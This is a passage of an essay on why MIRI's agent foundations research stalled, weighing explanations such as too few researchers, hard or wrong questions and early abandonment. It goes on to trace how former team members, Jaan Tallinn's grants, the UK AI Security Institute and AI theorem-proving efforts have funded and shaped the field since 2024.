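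## Hard questions, early abandonment or the wrong questions

MIRI's withdrawal explains why the researchers lost their jobs, but not why progress on several of their central problems had been so slow. One possible explanation is that too few people worked on them. People who think the questions were simply hard can agree that the field was tiny and that it stalled, but they would deny that more researchers would have helped much. People who think MIRI gave up early deny that the research had stopped producing results. If the questions were the wrong ones, the size of the field hardly matters.

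### Hard questions

This explanation assumes that the central problems need ideas nobody has had yet, and that a larger field would not find them much sooner. The first assumption is easy to accept for logical counterfactuals, which still lack a definition. Testing the second requires a problem with a longer history.

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For instance, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2. The equation x² + 1 = 3y has none, because a square never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Trying one set of numbers after another will find a solution if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

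No such procedure exists, but for 36 years nobody could have proved it, because mathematicians had no exact definition of a procedure. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied one in 1936, while working on a different question of Hilbert's. The proof still took another 34 years. In 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved that no procedure works for a wider class of equations, in which unknowns can also be exponents. To settle Hilbert's original question, someone only had to find a polynomial equation in which one unknown grows roughly exponentially with another. Yuri Matiyasevich found one in 1970, using the Fibonacci numbers.

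The number of people working on the problem probably mattered more after 1961 than before 1936. Before 1936 there were already many able number theorists, and more of them probably wouldn't have helped, because the missing concept came from logic. Two people found that concept independently in the same year, which suggests that earlier work in logic had made it possible. After 1961 it was clear exactly what was missing, and a larger group might well have found it sooner.

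Agent foundations has problems of both kinds. Work on logical counterfactuals resembles the period before 1936. The open questions about how fast a logical inductor's prices converge are more like the search after 1961, because Garrabrant and colleagues stated them precisely and few people then worked on them.

A field can be short of people and still gain little from adding them. As an invented example, suppose a problem needs three new ideas, one after another, and each researcher has a 2% chance per year of finding the next. Ten researchers would take an average of about 5.5 years per idea, or 16 years for all three. Forty would take about 1.8 years per idea, or 5 years for all three. But if people also need five years to absorb each idea before they can look for the next or use the result, both groups need another 15 years. The totals become about 31 and 20 years, so having four times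 as many researchers saves only about a third of the time.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with earlier undertakings by the person-years they took. It concludes that making AI safe seems harder than developing steam engines but probably less hard than the Apollo programme, and guesses that researchers have done 10–20% of the work. If five to twenty people worked mainly on agent foundations between 2014 and mid-2024, the field had roughly 50 to 200 person-years in all, which is very little for a new science. But measuring difficulty by person-years treats forty people working for one year as equal to one person working for forty, which is wrong if ideas have to come in order.

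One objection is that every unsolved problem looks hard. Before five people published a good answer in 2016, logical uncertainty would have looked extremely hard to anyone who knew it had been open since 1950. It may have stayed open that long because it was difficult, or only because few people had tried it with the right tools.

Past attempts at these problems give some evidence of whether they were too hard or were abandoned too early. If a problem is too hard for current methods, capable people with different training should get stuck in the same place. That is roughly what happened with logical counterfactuals, where Dai, MIRI's researchers and philosophers all lacked an account of impossible suppositions. Self-trust looks more like a problem that was short of researchers, since Demski and two colleagues proved new theorems in 2025 after a long period in which hardly anyone had worked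 on it. However, the theorems rest on strong assumptions, so the hardest part may remain unsolved.

### Early abandonment

The researchers still had plenty of ideas, but MIRI said it parted with the team because significant results seemed unlikely to arrive in time. The commenter who had drafted an open letter against the decision wanted the research to be ready in case AI systems became able to help with it before they became too dangerous.

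Early abandonment does not explain the oldest difficulties very well. Researchers had made little progress on defining logical counterfactuals since 2009, or on tiling since 2013, so a decision made in 2024 cannot be the cause. A more plausible cause is the change in 2017, when Soares and Fallenstein turned to other research and MIRI began to hire mostly engineers. But MIRI kept an agent foundations team for seven more years, and the team produced Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. Abandonment better explains why the field stopped growing after about 2018.

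MIRI's pessimism may also have kept people who would never have worked there from doing similar research elsewhere. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem that John Wentworth published in December 2024, thought that any serious approach to alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations. According to this commenter, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed when MIRI "essentially declared defeat". The commenter did not estimate how many people this affected, and many of them may have had their own reasons for doubt.

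The commenter who urged MIRI to sponsor the research for use during a pause argued that a pause is valuable only for what people do with the extra time, and that even if MIRI hoped to leave alignment to children with genetically enhanced intelligence, those children would benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

MIRI replied that its leaders lacked enough hope in agent foundations in particular, which weakens the idea that it stopped the research only because of a deadline. If time had been the only problem, a plan to gain more time should have made the research attractive again. MIRI remained open to other projects that would produce results only after a pause, so its leaders must have thought agent foundations was less promising than some other lines of research.

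The deadline may still explain part of their low hopes. MIRI thought a pause was unlikely, so research that needed one would probably never get the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme has a 60% chance of success if governments agree to a long pause and a 10% chance otherwise. If the chance of a pause is one in ten, the programme's overall chance is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15%. A sponsor could reasonably refuse to fund the programme and still believe the research would do well with enough time.

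Another commenter argued that MIRI should care about the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain useful insights. On this view, a ten-year pause with five researchers (50 researcher-years) is worth less than an eight-year pause with ten (80), and there is little point in delaying AI by a year if nobody does useful alignment research in that time. This is a good argument for funding some research during a pause, but it does not show that agent foundations is the research to fund. A third commenter asked whether MIRI was setting a particularly high bar for alignment research because other work seemed more important. If so, a project that falls short of MIRI's bar might still be well worth another sponsor's money.

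### Dewey's doubts

Daniel Dewey, a potential supporter who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, made the most careful case that MIRI chose the wrong questions. His *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) assessed the core of the 2014 agenda. In his simple version of MIRI's argument, designers with no satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic once people can no longer intervene. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed version, but none of their attempts captured MIRI's views very well or persuaded them.

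He agreed with much of the simple version. He found AIXI and causal decision theory unsatisfying for most of the reasons MIRI gave, and he thought some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if they did little other alignment research. Since he expected plenty of other research, he lowered his estimate to about 10%.

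One of his reasons was that he could not find any case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped someone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. He also thought the theories might be too demanding to approximate in practice, or might not match how a neural network reasons. He considered this especially likely if advanced AI arrived soon, because it would then resemble the machine learning systems of 2017. Today's most capable systems are large neural networks, which is closer to the case where he expected the theory to help least.

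Soares replied in the comments that AIXI had little influence because it combines ideas AI researchers were already using, such as penalties for complexity and searches through a tree of possible actions. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Bayesian arguments help researchers justify machine learning methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way. This is a fair answer about what theory can do in general, but it does not give the example Dewey was looking for, in which a theory like MIRI's had improved an actual system.

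Dewey also thought that promising basic science should have won more support from AI researchers. He accepted that MIRI's position outside universities and its unusual way of writing might put them off. But MIRI had written in much the same way about specifying an AI's values and making it accept correction, and those subjects had attracted prominent researchers. Stuart Russell, at Berkeley, had made the alignment of AI's values a central theme of his work. Since MIRI's reputation was roughly the same across these topics, the contrast suggests that AI researchers were reacting to the topic as well as to MIRI.

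His own counterexample was MIRI's decision theory, which also had few advocates in philosophy. He was fairly sure it was a significant step forward, based on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously, and he attributed its lack of advocates to social dynamics and poor communication. The same could have been true of MIRI's work in AI, but there he knew of no group of specialists who had studied the work and thought highly of it.

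### The alternative Dewey preferred

Dewey was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he took largely from Paul Christiano. If people endorse each step of an AI's reasoning, the AI is unlikely to reach a very harmful decision. The AI also would not need a perfect model of human judgement. Christiano argued that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to tell that they would not approve of being killed. An AI that starts with a roughly correct idea of what people want would ask them before acting, and they could correct its remaining mistakes.

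One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his proposal was concrete enough to write partly as code, which made it easier to criticise. He also thought MIRI would eventually face many of the same difficulties. A logical inductor, for example, has reliability problems much like those of a machine learning system. If he was right, machine learning researchers and MIRI's theorists shared some problems, and the charge that the theory was irrelevant is too sweeping.

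Soares also explained why MIRI could not match each of its problems to a particular disaster. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will have it, and designers will need to understand how the system reasons to direct it toward the right goal. He compared the mistakes he feared to a small decision made in the early 1970s, when the programming language C was designed to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That decision was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares expected most serious flaws to leave designers with a system that did not work, or one they could see was misaligned but could not fix, rather than to cause a catastrophe.

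This makes MIRI's position more reasonable than it seems from a list of exotic puzzles, but also harder to check. If a theory is supposed to provide general help with many failures, no single failure or success can show whether researchers needed it.

Dewey still wanted to support some of MIRI's research. Few others would do it if MIRI did not, so a 10% chance of its being very useful was enough for him. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the work was promising, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth. Doubts about relevance were thus one reason for Open Philanthropy not to enlarge the field. Because funders act on what they believe, the wrong-questions explanation can account for the lack of critical mass even if those doubts were mistaken.

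### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, doubted agent foundations more generally, because he thought it depended on an assumption he named "realism about rationality". A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, which physicists can define as mass times velocity and prove exact results about. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness, since the minds people know of are messy. Fitness is as important in biology as momentum is in physics, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings.

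If intelligence is like fitness, there may be no simple theory of ideal reasoning. More researchers would then prove more theorems about simplified agents but learn little from them about actual agents.

A critic of Ngo's view told a story about two groups of early astronomers. One insists that the planets move in circles because a circle is the simplest shape. The other thinks nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover how planets move. Ngo replied that planets happen to be easy to describe mathematically. He argued that if the two groups were studying what makes people happy or why new companies succeed, the first might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions while the second learned from experiments.

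Both examples are persuasive because we already know how easy each subject is to formalise, which we don't know about intelligence. The results of agent foundations are mixed evidence on this question. A single condition on betting implied most of the properties people wanted from logical uncertainty, as a realist would expect, but nobody has found anything as neat for logical counterfactuals.

In a 2025 comment on *Agent foundations*, Ngo wrote that he had changed his position dramatically and now held a view very close to the one he had criticised. He thought researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gave no detailed argument there, so his change of mind is more a reason to re-examine the question than to consider it settled.

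The dispute over realism may also matter less than it seems. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (Rice 2020) set out several ways a theory of agency might deserve to be the main priority of alignment research. A commenter thought one could instead consider all the research that people will eventually need, and ask which questions can already be stated and worked on. Someone who doubts that intelligence has a simple theory might still study logical uncertainty on those grounds. But this approach selects questions partly because they are easy to start, which is much the same reason Soares and Fallenstein had chosen most of their 2014 topics.

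### The demand for experiments

Altair's August 2025 essay defends research that can't rely on observations as science does and lacks the freedom of pure mathematics. He found it hard to think of an experiment that would help him. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and building one to find out how it behaves would be dangerous. He also thought existing AI models did not display what he was trying to understand. In his view, people already have enough information about agents and need to make sense of it.

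The longest reply came from an anonymous critic who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety. The critic pointed out that researchers can already study two kinds of agent: people, who are fairly intelligent and sometimes pursue goals, and AI models, on which anyone can run cheap experiments. If a theory of agency doesn't help us understand either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI. Soares himself had predicted that such an AI would be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal.

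The critic also complained that the field's models were developed before the rise of deep learning and supposedly applied to any system, regardless of its architecture, algorithms or training data. According to the critic, the vast majority of pure mathematics never finds a practical use, but the stories mathematicians often tell are about the abstract ideas that later proved useful.

Generality is not always a fault, because a theorem about all programs also applies to neural networks, however engineers trained them. But such a theorem may be too weak to matter, or may depend on an assumption that the network does not satisfy. For example, the theorems about logical induction hold for any system that meets the logical induction criterion, but nobody has shown that a language model comes close to meeting it.

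Another commenter defended armchair work by listing concepts that began as thought, including Turing machines and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, so the many failures of pure theory do not rule it out. The critic answered that the theories in physics succeeded because scientists later tested them and threw out the bad ones, and that someone who cannot imagine a relevant experiment has no way to find out that a theory is wrong.

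Altair thought this exaggerated his position. He constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality, and he wanted his work to lead eventually to testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but he had no theory to test yet. After a little more than three years of work, he thought he might need a few more. Asking for a few more years is reasonable for one researcher but harder to justify for the field as a whole, which had been at work since 2013.

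Altair's favourite precedent was Turing, who he thought had worked out the theory of computation in order to build better computers. Two commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure logic that Hilbert had posed, and that his practical work on computers came later. Altair accepted that he was not very sure of the history. Turing's theory did come before the machines, but he is a poor example of someone choosing the right theory with a practical goal in mind, which is what agent foundations is trying to do.

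Mateusz Bagiński, a commenter who was otherwise largely persuaded, said that studying agency might be more like studying complex systems than studying computation. Researchers can prove some results about complex systems but have to discover much of their behaviour by observation and simulation. He thought nobody could know in advance which of the two agency would resemble.

One reader compared the field to string theory, which describes energies that no laboratory can reach, and asked for a prediction about a real system. Cole Wyeth offered one based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives more weight to sequences that short programs can produce. He had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting such sequences from the examples in a prompt, without extra training, and reported that they apparently are. He also mentioned Peter Bloem's result that first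 training a model on a similar task improves its predictions of ordinary text.

This evidence counters the claim that the theory cannot be connected to current AI, though Wyeth called it very loose. It also concerns prediction, which is the oldest part of the subject and the closest to machine learning. Nobody in the discussion offered a comparable test for logical counterfactuals or tiling.

### Wentworth's reversal of the charge

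Critics of agent foundations say it studies problems nobody needs to solve. Wentworth made the same complaint about almost everyone else in alignment. He compared them to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there.

He explained this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge them. He soon has small results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. After many such choices, most of the field is working on whatever produces results quickly.

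Wentworth admitted that this selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones, so the model cannot show that Bob is wasting his time. Wentworth assumed that he was, and referred readers elsewhere for the arguments. A later reviewer of the postmortem argued that much of what Wentworth called looking under the streetlight was sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also accused him of getting checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of the scholars at MATS. A more favourable reviewer liked his account of selection but thought that people with good research taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

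The most useful part of the model for agent foundations is the link between a problem's difficulty and the size of its field. Suppose 100 people try a hard problem, 100 try an easy one, and only those with results after a year stay. If 5% of the first group and 50% of the second have results, five researchers remain on the hard problem and fifty on the easy one. An observer who sees the five might blame the slow progress on a lack of people, when the slow progress drove the others away.

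Wentworth did not think ordinary recruitment would solve this. Many of the alignment field's recruits came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources. In his experience, typical science and engineering students from these clubs lacked the technical knowledge to begin making progress on the hardest problems. He thought the work needed roughly the ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, though he had no doctorate himself. He also wanted such people to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that the field's preference for easy results would not draw them away from the hardest problems.

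On this view, the field lacked suitable people, and adding many unsuitable ones would not have helped. This is still a critical-mass explanation, but a narrower one, and counting researchers can't test it. Altair put more weight on numbers, hoping that a field as large as nuclear physics or cosmology once was might learn enough about agents to keep people safe. But physicists could check their theories against measurements, which may be why adding people to physics worked so well. Without an agreed way to recognise mistakes, a large field could grow for years in the wrong direction.

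### Telling the explanations apart

New evidence could distinguish between these explanations, although more than one may be true. Logical counterfactuals may be too hard for anyone at present, while the open questions about logical induction may need only a few mathematicians to work on them. It is therefore better to judge each problem separately than to judge the field as a whole.

Money and recruits will usually arrive together, so their effects will be hard to separate. The most informative cases would be a grant that pays the same researchers to continue, or newcomers who already have university salaries. Quick results from the same few people would support the early abandonment explanation, because the field would have recovered without growing, whereas results that came only after several newcomers joined would support the critical mass explanation. If AI systems do much of the mathematics,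 headcounts will become a poor measure of effort, and a sudden solution might show only that the problem had needed more work than people could do.

All four explanations are compatible with a rise in publications, so counting papers will do little to distinguish between them. The important questions are whether the papers solve central problems and whether anyone outside the field then uses the answers.

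| Explanation | New recruits | Added money | Revived problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Each researcher achieves more as the field grows, and recruiting gets easier | Helps mainly when it pays for more researchers | Move once several people work on them together |
| Hard questions | Newcomers get stuck where earlier researchers did, and many leave | Produces papers on side questions but few central results | Stay stuck until a new concept arrives, perhaps from another subject |
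| Early abandonment | Useful but not essential, since the earlier researchers can continue without them | Restores the earlier pace quickly, even if the field stays small | Move soon after funding returns, through ideas that researchers already had |
| Wrong questions | Prove more theorems, but people who build or test AI do not use them | Produces more results without making AI systems safer | May be solved without changing how anyone designs or checks an AI system |

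## Research since the team left MIRI

When the Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024, its members had to find new funding for their research. How well they did so is a rough test of whether the field could survive without its main sponsor.

### The former team

Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, the two former members whose work is easiest to track, both continued their research. Demski spent much of the first half of 2024 discussing MIRI's decision and, later, applying for grants and looking for a job, which slowed his research even before the split took effect. That August, he wrote that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work.

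Demski asked readers to support him through Patreon, a website for monthly donations. A commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level. To earn $120,000 a year, for instance, he would need 200 people paying $50 a month, but only 20 paying $500. He added a $500 level, and someone promptly took it. He still didn't expect Patreon to become his main income.

In January 2025 he began working with four students through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which people join a research project led by someone more experienced. According to *Understanding Trust overview presentations*, most of the group planned to keep meeting every Thursday after the camp ended that spring. Two of the students, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-authored *Understanding Trust*, the paper with the new theorems on self-trust.

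Demski explains in *Understanding Trust project update* that he had drafted the paper in 2024, before the students arrived, so its theorems are poor evidence that adding people led to progress on the problem. The project did give him regular collaborators on a subject where, in late 2024, he knew of nobody else still active. He also recorded most of the meetings, hoping to publish videos explaining the research, but admitted that he had turned out to be bad at that part of the work. He wrote the update at the request of Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects.

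MATS's profile of Abram Demski, written for applicants to its training programme, still described him as independent in December 2025. MATS later listed him as a research scientist at AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. One project that MATS advertised under his name is about when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human progress in science and philosophy and the other represents progress by AI. The inductors update their beliefs as they learn, whereas the theorems in *Understanding Trust* are about agents that follow UDT. The project continues the narrow programme, since it applies logical induction, the main result of 2016, to a problem MIRI took up in 2013.

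If the work on trust succeeds, it should eventually produce advice for engineers who build language models. In a more speculative project, Demski tries to guess that advice in advance and turn it into machine learning research that might make current systems safer, according to a 2026 MATS profile. A wrong guess would do little harm, and a good one would give outsiders something to test long before the theory is finished.

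### AFFINE

The commenter who had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision spent several weeks trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship for the researchers and advising on how to form a new organisation. Sponsorship seemed likely to work for most of them individually, but they had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. Another commenter thought they shouldn't try to agree on an agenda yet, because an umbrella organisation could host people with separate projects, and it would be a good sign if they later converged. The first commenter mostly accepted this.

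AFFINE began as that kind of umbrella, applying for money on behalf of several former MIRI staff. Someone involved later commented that it had received only relatively small amounts. The researchers therefore still seemed likely to apply for grants separately. The same person hoped that a more structured organisation would appear, or that someone would join AFFINE and work out how to make it serve the field better.

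The money AFFINE applied for came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how the fund advises him. That year, twelve evaluators in three panels estimated how much good each additional dollar given to an applicant would do. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts.

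AFFINE's share was $244,000, with $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. That would pay two researchers for a year at $120,000 each. Eisenstat's own research programme received $593,000. The evaluators and Tallinn were evidently more willing to fund one researcher than the organisation meant to house several.

In 2024 MIRI decided against hosting the whole team under fiscal sponsorship. But half of Eisenstat's grant was to go through MIRI, so Eisenstat's break with MIRI was less complete than the announcement suggested. The other half was to go through Ashgro, the charity that also receives AFFINE's money.

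MIRI's leaders, Soares and Bourgon, also had some influence over the round as members of its six-person main panel. The panel contributed $251,000 to Eisenstat's total and $43,000 to AFFINE's technical research, but nothing to AFFINE's algorithm design. The published figures are for the panel as a whole, so they don't show what either man thought of his former colleagues' proposals.

### The other groups

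The same round also funded much of the surrounding field. The table gives the recommended amounts in thousands of dollars. Tallinn pays the conditional part only if the recipient raises money from other donors.

| Recipient | Main research question | Recommended | Conditional part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | How minds form concepts that other minds can share | 593 | 0 |
| AFFINE | Various, including self-trust | 244 | 0 |
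| CORAL | How agents can learn in worlds they cannot fully model | 140 | 0 |
| John Wentworth | Whether different minds settle on the same concepts | 258 | 0 |
| David Lorell | The same question, with Wentworth | 230 | 0 |
| PIBBSS | What living and social systems can teach about intelligence | 1,014 | 994 |
| ACS Research | How agents combine into larger agents | 706 | 306 |
| Timaeus | How training shapes what a neural network learns | 276 | 206 |

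CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is Vanessa Kosoy's group, which develops infra-Bayesianism and the wider mathematical theory of learning around it. CORAL, AFFINE and Eisenstat come closest to continuing the narrow programme. Their three grants total $977,000, just under 3% of the $34.33 million the fund recommended in the round. That is a generous count, because Eisenstat's work on concepts is fairly far from decision theory and self-trust. The total is also probably less than agent foundations cost MIRI in 2019, though the recipients may have other income.

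PIBBSS, since renamed Principles of Intelligence, was offered more than all three, but only $20,000 of its grant was certain. The other $994,000 depended on other donors giving an equal sum by the end of June 2026.

Wentworth and Lorell received $488,000 between them. They study natural abstractions, the idea that different minds will tend to find the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten people work on this full-time, and names four, including Eisenstat.

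Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, does not appear on the fund's published list. In 2025 it offered a ten-week fellowship that successful fellows might extend to a full-time year. AISTR reported in a newsletter that fellows would work in groups of roughly five to seven, some collaborating and others working alone. The range of possible subjects is wide. In *About this wiki*, his introduction to Dovetail's research agenda, Altair warns that most researchers in the field would accept very few statements about it without changes. He wrote the agenda as linked pages because he found it hard to put the ideas in a single order.

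Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs the conference for which Demski drafted his paper on trust. The events calendar AI Safety Tracker advertised Iliad's August 2026 meeting in Berkeley as five days with more than 100 researchers, roughly three times the attendance of MIRI's 2013 workshops. But agent foundations was only one of six subjects listed, which also included singular learning theory (the mathematics Timaeus uses) and the use of debate to supervise AI systems. If the participants had divided evenly among the six, about 17 would have come for agent foundations.

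Some people who are enthusiastic about the broad field share MIRI's doubts about the narrow one. One forum commenter agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the research MIRI used to fund probably wouldn't yield many useful results, but was optimistic about natural abstractions and singular learning theory. Growth in those subjects is therefore weak evidence about whether research on MIRI's original questions has recovered.

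### Government money

The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is by far the largest new source of money for theory. Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, described it in August 2025 as a £15 million fund. By June 2026 it had reached £30 million.

Irving wanted the fund to bring in experts who had never worked on AI safety. He announced an invitation-only conference in London that October and named the subjects he was recruiting from, which included complexity theory, the dynamics of learning and software verification, but not decision theory or self-trust. He posted the announcement on a discussion site for users of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Agent foundations never had recruitment like this, in which a government fund approached specialists on a site they already used.

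Even so, parts of the fund's agenda come close to agent foundations. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* cites Kosoy's work in one of its open questions. The institute wants a language for hypotheses that keeps the preference for simplicity in Solomonoff's theory of prediction but allows fast computation. An agent using it should be able to find its best plan, and researchers should be able to calculate the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses because it has to learn about its world first. The time for both calculations should grow only polynomially with the length of the description. The aim is to prove results about systems that could run on the largest computers, which critics of AIXI and logical induction had asked for.

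Another question is about an agent that can run computations internally without knowing what program they follow. The agent has to learn the program from a small number of queries, and the researcher has to prove a limit on the agent's errors. MIRI would have called much of this logical uncertainty, but the institute presents it as a problem about language models that call other models and run code. The institute says it knows of no earlier work on either question. A learning theorist could work on both without having heard of the 2014 agenda.

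### Several employers and one main donor

The researchers no longer share an employer. Demski is at AFFINE, Eisenstat has his own programme, Kosoy runs a laboratory and Wentworth works with Lorell. If one of these arrangements ended, the others could continue, whereas the team at MIRI depended on a single employer.

However, one man, Tallinn, funded all of them in the same round of grants. If his priorities changed, most of the narrow programme could lose funding at once. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to recommend another $20 million to $40 million in grants in the autumn of 2026, so he had not withdrawn from AI safety in general.

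This dependence seems less dangerous than the old one. At MIRI, the team lost its place when two people stopped expecting results soon enough. The fund designed its process to favour proposals that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if others are indifferent. A project that loses one supporter can therefore survive if it finds another. The fund also uses matching grants partly to make recipients less dependent on it, though none of its grants to AFFINE, Eisenstat or CORAL were matching grants.

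Other funding is mostly small or meant for other subjects. Demski receives money through Patreon and Manifund. Dovetail and Iliad must have had other supporters in 2025 unless Tallinn paid them outside the published list. The British fund is large enough to support the whole narrow programme for many years, but its agenda covers only the parts closest to learning theory.

### New people

A field that had reached critical mass would attract people who had never worked at MIRI. Newcomers can now enter agent foundations through several programs. MATS has a theory track for people with "deep mathematical maturity", which covers agent foundations as well as the theory of interpretability and the welfare of AI systems. Dovetail has its fellowship, and Demski's four students came through AI Safety Camp. Cole Wyeth, who led the 2025 extension of reflective oracles, was not among the twelve people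 MIRI credited with its agent foundations work in 2018.

These numbers could be enough for a field this small. If ten people worked full-time on the narrow programme and three left each year, it would need three lasting newcomers a year to stay the same size. One group of Dovetail fellows and one set of AI Safety Camp students make about ten candidates, so about a third of them would need to stay.

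But researchers need a salary to stay in the field. The possible full-time year at Dovetail is the closest thing the field has to a junior research post, and AFFINE's 2025 grant would have covered about two researchers. Most of Demski's students wanted to continue, but they had a weekly meeting rather than a paid job. MIRI's summer programme had the same weakness.

### Whether the results connect

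Separate lines of research have come together most clearly in the work on concepts. In *Condensation*, Demski explains Eisenstat's theory of how a mind should choose latent variables, the hidden quantities it uses to organise what it observes. Demski thinks the theory's aims and methods resemble those of Wentworth's work on natural latents.

Suppose there are thermometers in two rooms of a house and another in the garden. The weather affects all three readings, the heating affects only the two indoors, and a fault in one thermometer affects only its own reading. Someone who sees only the readings could separate these causes by which readings each one influences. In his September 2026 talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) used latent (hidden) variables of this kind. He presented a proof that any two such sets of variables for the same observations approximately match,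 under certain conditions on the information the variables carry.

If the conditions hold for real minds, the theorem would help explain two things researchers have already observed, that people can learn words from each other and that different neural networks develop partly similar representations. This makes the work easier to defend than most agent foundations research against the complaint that it explains nothing measurable. However, the theorem does not show that any actual network meets its conditions.

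Eisenstat and Wentworth arrived at similar theories from different starting points. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that neither was working on a problem of purely personal interest. It would be stronger evidence of a working field if one of them used the other's theorems to prove something new. Demski's explanation makes that more likely by helping people other than the inventor understand the theory.

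The talk is also a small sign of academic interest. A website that publishes recordings from mathematics institutes carries it and another from the same week by Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 reviews. In *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) offered a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising fact about a computation has a good explanation. He argued that explaining the complex behaviour of neural networks would be one of the most important contributions mathematicians could make to AI safety. Such talks can interest mathematicians in the problems, but they do not create university posts.

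Outside the study of concepts, there is still little research in the narrow programme. Demski does most of the continuing work on self-trust, and logical counterfactuals still have no accepted definition.

### AI systems that prove theorems

All these counts assume that people do the mathematics. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from AISI and Timaeus announced in June 2026, is betting that AI systems will soon do much of it. Irving leads its research. It wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, much of it for computing. At that size, it would be several times larger than agent foundations in the narrow sense has ever been.

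Resolution lists agent foundations as a promising subject, under game theory, but the final choice depends on which research directors join. It expects that some of the field's ideas could be useful sooner than their inventors planned, if researchers combine them with methods for training and supervising language models.

Resolution argues for theory because real progress is hard to tell from apparent progress. An AI system can produce far more research than anyone can read, and much of it may be wrong. A proof is a good filter because someone can check it without trusting whoever wrote it. Resolution therefore thinks theory makes it possible to automate more of the research, with experiments as a second filter. It concedes that the proofs will be about simplified models, so even a correct proof will not settle whether a real system is safe.

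The evidence that AI can supply the proofs is already strong. Resolution's main example is the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, and in 2026 an AI system disproved this.

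But Erdős had stated the question exactly, and nobody has stated the problem of logical counterfactuals that precisely. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and it said in June 2026 that AI systems were still worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving. Mathematicians learn this judgement over many years, largely from mentors. Where research depends on it, some of an AI system's mistakes will also be very hard to catch.

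How much automation helps therefore depends on how much of the time is spent on proofs. Suppose a result takes ten months, and AI makes the proving twenty times faster. If finding the right definitions took four months and proving took six, the total falls to 4.3 months. If the definitions took nine months and the proof took one, it falls only to about nine.

AI systems might take the place of the few extra mathematicians the field never hired to work on the open questions about how fast a logical inductor's prices converge. They could also check the self-trust theorems that Demski and colleagues published as sketches, and look for weaker assumptions under which the theorems still hold. An AI system could quickly test a proposed definition of logical counterfactuals against the five-and-ten problem and other known difficulties, but a person or an AI system would still have to propose the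 definition.

Automation may therefore reduce the number of people the field needs, but the field would still depend on a few good ones. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much money alignment can usefully spend, and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It does not plan to train people who need substantial mentoring, although it expects new ideas to become more valuable as AI takes over other work. If other large organisations hire the same way, small programmes such as Dovetail's and Demski's will have to train most of the people who might supply those ideas.
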